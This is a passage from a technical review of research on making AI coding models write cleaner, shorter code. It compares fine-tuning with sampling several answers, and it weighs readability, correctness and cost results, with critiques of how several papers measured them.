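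Some of the rules also improve the code in other ways. Opening a file in a `with` statement takes fewer lines than opening and closing it separately, and Python then closes the file even if an error occurs. Other rules are safe only for some values. One rule combines `a = 1` and `b = 1` into `a = b = 1`, which is safe for numbers. But if the value is an empty list, both names then refer to the same list, so adding an item to one also changes the other.

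On HumanEval, the model's answers had 18% fewer tokens after training, and the share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 47.4% to 61.2%. Shorter code is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the training also gave the model 828 worked examples. Liu, Huang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the original, longer versions of the same programs, which would have been a fairer comparison.

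They also compared the trained model with three ways of prompting an untrained one. Four developers scored how easy the code was to understand, for 50 problems:

| Method | "Generated" tokens | Prompt tokens | Difference | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for shorter code | 214 | 152 | 62 | 2.66 |
| Prompt lists the ten rules | 485 | 451 | 34 | 2.70 |
| Prompt adds examples | 892 | 853 | 40 | 2.44 |
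| Fine-tuned model | 162 | 114 | 48 | 2.70 |

The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning gives much shorter output than any of the prompts may rest on a miscount. The "generated" count rises almost exactly in step with the length of the prompt, which suggests that it includes the prompt. The timings also suggest this, because the untrained model took half as long with the ten rules as with the simple request, although its "generated" count was more than twice as high. If the difference column is the true length of the output, listing the rules in the prompt shortened the code more than fine-tuning did.

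The paper also describes the trained model's code as significantly more readable, but its score for ease of understanding was 0.04 higher than with the simple request and no higher than with the rules. These scores are fair evidence that the mild rules did little harm to readability. They don't show that shorter code is easier to read than ordinary code, because the developers did not score code from a model with no instruction to be brief.

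The experiment by Yin and colleagues described earlier, which used the shortest of many correct solutions as examples, is better evidence that a model can learn to write shorter programs that still work, but they did not ask anyone to read those programs.

If the only aim is to save computing time, the code that people read doesn't have to be shorter. *Token Sugar* (2025) trains a model to write common code patterns in a compact shorthand, which an ordinary program then expands into normal code. In the paper's example, the model writes 23 tokens instead of 40, and the developer sees the same code. A team that uses token counts to reduce costs could try this before penalising long variable names.

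### One default style or many?

A good default matters because most people keep it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to notice, but most users still kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change a month later. If people treat a style setting the same way, the default will determine how most of the code looks. A single default is also easier to test than dozens of personal styles, and it keeps the code consistent when several people use the same assistant on a project.

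No single coding style suits everyone. Gao and colleagues point out that beginners may want more comments, while experienced developers may care more about concise names and simple logic. They propose a way to adjust a model's style without retraining it. For each of three qualities (comments, naming and cyclomatic complexity), they compare the model's internal activity on contrasting examples and extract a direction that represents the difference. Adding that direction while the model is writing strengthens the quality. They keep the three directions at right angles so that asking for more comments interferes less with the structure of the code.

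This needs only a few dozen examples per quality, so it could suit preferences too specific to justify a training run. But much of the paper's analysis concerns how well the model answers questions about readable and correct code. In a pilot test, better answers to the readability questions correlated with a stronger tendency to write readable code, which is encouraging but indirect evidence.

Adapting code to each user can also leave a file with two styles when a student and an expert both work on it, and whoever maintains the file later inherits both. Adapting replies doesn't cause this problem, so it makes sense to adapt the explanation to the person and the code to the project. The reply can explain `n % 2` to the student, so the file doesn't need a comment that everyone else has to read. OpenAI similarly advises developers to describe a project's conventions to GPT-6.2, including when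 to reuse existing code and how narrowly to limit a change.

That division doesn't settle whether code such as the port check should be there. The check is clutter if another part of the program already validates the settings, but it may prevent an outage if nothing else does. The model can determine which is true only by reading the rest of the project, and a penalty on effort discourages that.

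## Does training beat sampling several answers and keeping the cleanest?

A team can get cleaner code without training by asking a model for several answers, running tests and an analyser on each, and keeping the cleanest one that works. When Kadam allowed both approaches the same number of answers, training left fewer analyser warnings than sampling, but AI judges and human raters saw little difference in the code.

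### Why sampling is the fair baseline

This kind of sampling is called best-of-n. It changes which answer the user sees but leaves the model unchanged. Researchers often use it as a baseline for RLHF, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and some expensive tiers of chat products use related techniques.

Suppose a model writes clean, working code 40% of the time, and training raises that to 60%. If the original model answers four times, the chance that at least one answer is clean and works is $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%. For the trained model it is 97%. A paper that compared four answers from the trained model with one from the original would report a jump from 40% to 97%, most of which comes from sampling. A fair test samples the same number of answers from each model.

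These figures assume a ranking rule that always picks the best answer. The best of four answers then beats a new fifth answer 80% of the time, ignoring ties, because each of the five is equally likely to be the best. Sampling also stays close to the original model, with a KL divergence of at most $\ln 4 - 3/4 = 0.64$. In worked examples, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that best-of-n comes close to the highest win rate that any method could reach at the same divergence. Sampling is therefore hard for training to beat, at least when the same ranking rule judges the results.

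That standard may be a poor one. A model trained to avoid Pylint warnings should produce fewer of them, and so should a sampler that discards answers with warnings. Testing whether the code is better requires a measure that neither method used, such as the human comparisons Robeyns and Aitchison collected.

### How Kadam set up the comparison

Kadam fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma 4 assistants. One has 31 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The other has about 25 billion (Google calls it 26B) but uses only 3.8 billion at a time. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each model went through three separate kinds of training:

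- SFT used solutions that passed their tests and had no analyser findings.
- DPO used pairs of solutions that both passed, and preferred the one with fewer findings.
- Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward for passing the tests and having no findings.

In the main comparison, every method could make four calls to the model per task. The ranking rule first discarded answers that failed the example tests in the prompt, then chose the remaining answer with the lowest weighted count of findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, a tool that looks for vulnerable packages. It did not use the hidden tests used for scoring. The trained models also produced four answers per task, ranked by the same rule, so any difference from ordinary best-of-4 should come from the training. Kadam ran everything three times and averaged the results.

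SonarQube counted the maintainability issues. Its count isn't independent of either method, because it also imports reports from the three tools in the ranking rule. The independent measures were cognitive complexity, human ratings, and length-corrected scores from two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude's scores agreed fairly well with the human ratings.

### Fewer warnings, but similar ratings

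These results are for the 31-billion-parameter model. Line counts exclude blank lines and comments, and the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scores from 1 to 5.

| Method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Issues per program | Lines per program | Cognitive complexity | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 1.01 | 38.2 | 9.83 | 3.74 |
| Best-of-4 | 19.2 | 0.64 | 33.3 | 8.86 | 4.48 |
| SFT, best-of-4 | 16.7 | 0.56 | 33.7 | 8.46 | 4.54 |
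| DPO, best-of-4 | 15.1 | 0.55 | 36.6 | 8.73 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-4 | 12.9 | 0.43 | 33.2 | 8.39 | 4.51 |

All three kinds of training reduced the rate of issues by more than the margin of error (about 2.2). Reinforcement learning did best, with a third fewer issues than sampling alone. On programs this short, that is about one fewer issue per five programs.

The trained models' judge scores were at most 0.06 points above the best-of-4 score, which is within the margin of 0.11. The differences in complexity were also too small to distinguish from chance. Sampling had already raised the judge score by 0.74 points. One possible reason is that removing the worst findings makes code visibly better and removing the rest matters less. Another is that the judge score was already 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for it to rise.

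Training did not make the code more concise than sampling did. Best-of-4 shortened the average program by 13%. SFT and reinforcement learning produced programs of about the same length, and the DPO model's programs were 10% longer than those from sampling alone.

Training did slightly better on the 26B model. Reinforcement learning reduced issues from 20.7 to 14.0 per thousand lines and raised the judge score from 4.27 to 4.44. SFT raised the score to 4.37, while DPO lowered it to 4.19. These differences in score are small, but they exceed the margin of error for that model, and the second judge's scores moved in the same directions on one of the two models. Kadam's summary that fine-tuning improves only the analysers' counts is therefore a little too strong.

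Human ratings don't settle whether training beats sampling. Averaged over both models, ratings for the three kinds of training were 0.02 to 0.07 points higher than for best-of-4, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The raters saw only 110 programs per model, spread across all the techniques in the study, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

More sampling narrows the gap in warnings too. With 16 answers, the original 31B model produced 13.4 warnings per thousand lines, close to the rate for the model trained with reinforcement learning when it had four. Reinforcement learning was the only training method that still clearly beat the original model when both had 16 answers.

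### Did the code still work?

HumanEval+ is HumanEval with many more tests. Kadam also used LiveCodeBench problems published after Gemma 4's training data ended in January 2025, and programming contests held after 1 July 2026. The table gives the share of problems that the 31B model solved.

| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Contests after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 96.1% | 69.9% | 27.7% |
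| Best-of-4 | 94.0% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| SFT, best-of-4 | 87.4% | 78.3% | 27.3% |
| DPO, best-of-4 | 85.5% | 77.8% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-4 | 88.3% | 79.8% | 28.1% |

On HumanEval+, the trained models scored about 8 to 11 points (roughly 13 to 17 problems) below the original model's single answer and 6 to 9 points below best-of-4. On the recent contests, none of the differences exceeded the margin of about six points.

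Kadam offers two explanations. The first is contamination. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the original model may have seen its problems and solutions, and fine-tuning may have disturbed answers it had partly memorised. The second is a ceiling effect. A model that scores 96% can fall much further than it can rise, and an unusually high score is often partly luck. The 26B model started lower, at 89.2%, and scored between 88.7% and 92.9% after training.

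Results on the later contests fit both explanations, because no model had seen those problems and no model was near the maximum score. A ceiling explains the lack of gains better than it explains the loss of a dozen or more problems, so contamination seems more likely to have caused most of the drop, though the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Training could also have caused a smaller loss of general ability. If it had made the 31B model lose a tenth of the contest problems it could solve, the model's score would have fallen by less than three points, which is too small a drop to detect with the contests. LiveCodeBench provides stronger evidence against such a loss, because a drop of a tenth there would have been about seven points, more than the margin of error, and the trained models scored slightly above best-of-4.

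The drop in correctness also makes the style results harder to interpret, because Kadam counted issues in every program, including incomplete ones that failed their tests. Counting issues only in working programs would show how much of the improvement came from including the failed ones.

Sampling has a similar weakness. As the number of answers rose from one to 16, the original 31B model's HumanEval+ score fell from 96.1% to 90.9%, and the 26B model's from 89.2% to 85.5%. Kadam suspects that with more answers to choose from, the ranking rule more often picks a minimal program that passes the examples but fails the hidden tests.

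### What if the assistant answers only once?

The best argument for training is that it is done once, while best-of-4 requires three extra answers for every request. For a coding agent, that means three more complete attempts at the task. Sampling also works better when there are tests to run, and a programmer typing in an editor often has none for the line being written. So it matters how well a trained model does with a single answer.

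| Method | 31B: issues per 1,000 lines | 31B: HumanEval+ | 26B: issues per 1,000 lines | 26B: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | 26.5 | 96.1% | 28.9 | 89.2% |
| SFT, one answer | 24.8 | 88.4% | 28.1 | 90.5% |
| DPO, one answer | 20.6 | 80.4% | 24.4 | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 23.7 | 86.7% | 20.2 | 95.3% |
| Original, best-of-4 | 19.2 | 94.0% | 20.7 | 86.4% |

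With a single answer, no trained version of the 31B model matched best-of-4 sampling. DPO came closest, but its HumanEval+ score was nearly 16 points below the original model's. SFT barely reduced the issues, so most of its apparent success in the four-answer comparison came from sampling.

On the 26B model, reinforcement learning matched best-of-4 sampling with one answer per problem instead of four, and it solved more HumanEval+ problems. This favors training, but the result comes from one model. The published judge scores for single answers cover only prompting and retrieval, so they don't show whether the trained model's single answers read as well as those chosen by best-of-4.

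When training works this well, it can soon pay for itself. The six training runs cost $2,232 in fine-tuning charges, or about $370 each. If an extra answer cost a tenth of a cent, a trained model that saved three of them per request would recover the cost of one run after roughly 124,000 requests. At the rate Cursor reported for its Tab model, that would take less than a minute. Kadam left the cost of training out of the four-call budget, which tilts the comparison towards training for a team with few users but matters little for a popular assistant.

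Kadam also retrained the 31B model with ten published methods and compared them with sampling. Earlier sections described three of these methods, which all used one answer per task. The maximum Pylint score is 10, and the last column combines HumanEval+ with MBPP+.

| Method | Pylint score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one answer | 6.83 | 93.8% |
| SFT and DPO on CodeUltraFeedback | 6.98 | 94.7% |
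| SFT on examples cleaned of code smells | 7.21 | 92.9% |
| REAL | 7.59 | 87.9% |
| Original, best-of-2 | 7.45 | 90.6% |

None of the three methods used Pylint as its main training signal, so the Pylint score is a fairly independent check on them. Cleaned examples and REAL both improved the score by more than the margin of error (about 0.3), while the gain from CodeUltraFeedback could be chance. REAL did about as well as sampling two answers and keeping the cleaner one (best-of-2). That comparison somewhat favors best-of-2, because its ranking rule uses Pylint.

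The ten methods were part of a larger comparison of 66 published techniques, most of which didn't involve training. Only one technique, CodeChain, beat best-of-n (about four answers) by more than the margin of error on the main measure of what it was meant to improve. CodeChain has a model revise its own code and involves no training. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about two such wins.

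### How far do these results reach?

Few other studies could confirm or contradict these findings. Kadam reviewed 124 studies of training for better code and sorted the qualities they targeted into three groups: readability and maintainability, efficiency, and security. Of these studies, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality they had not targeted. A model trained to write secure code might have become harder to read, and in most cases nobody checked. (An AI model extracted these data from the papers. Kadam reviewed them, and a second person who recoded a sample agreed with 86% of the entries.)

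The experiment is the work of one author, Kadam, who fine-tuned only two models, both from the same family. The maintainability results come mostly from short Python tasks whose prompts already stated a requirement, such as a naming style, so they don't quite show what the models write by default. On the longer tasks of DeepSWE, the original 31B model solved only 15.5% and the trained versions solved around 14%. These rates are too similar and too low to show how training affects a capable agent.

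All the training in the main comparison also used analysers and tests. Training with a reward based on maintainers' judgements or the size of an edit might do better against sampling. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on smaller repairs doesn't show whether it would, because one of its checks equalised the number of answers sampled during training, not the number sampled when someone uses the trained model.

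### Do stronger models need this training?

Instead of training or sampling, a team could use a better model. Kadam collected single answers from thirteen current models and found that those that solved more contest problems wrote code with fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96). The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 22% of the problems and averaged 29.2 issues, while the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 70% and averaged 21.4. Judge scores also rose with the share of problems solved (a correlation of 0.90), but the main measure of the code's speed hardly did (0.22).

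Three small open models score far below the rest and could have produced much of that pattern by themselves. Without them, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is still −0.93.

The correlation can't show that greater ability causes cleaner code. Stronger models also differ in size, data and training, and some developers now reward style directly. The tests-only training by Yao and colleagues also counts against a simple causal link, because it improved correctness but not type-checking results.

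Sampling can still help a strong model. Best-of-4 reduced Opus 5.5's issues from 21.4 to 15.3 per thousand lines and raised its judge score from 4.30 to 4.73, though the judge was Opus 5.5 itself. The 31B Gemma model with best-of-4 produced fewer issues per thousand lines than a single answer from Opus 5.5 (19.2 against 21.4), even though it solved less than half as many contest problems. Kadam could not fine-tune Opus 5.5, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would improve a model that already writes relatively clean code.
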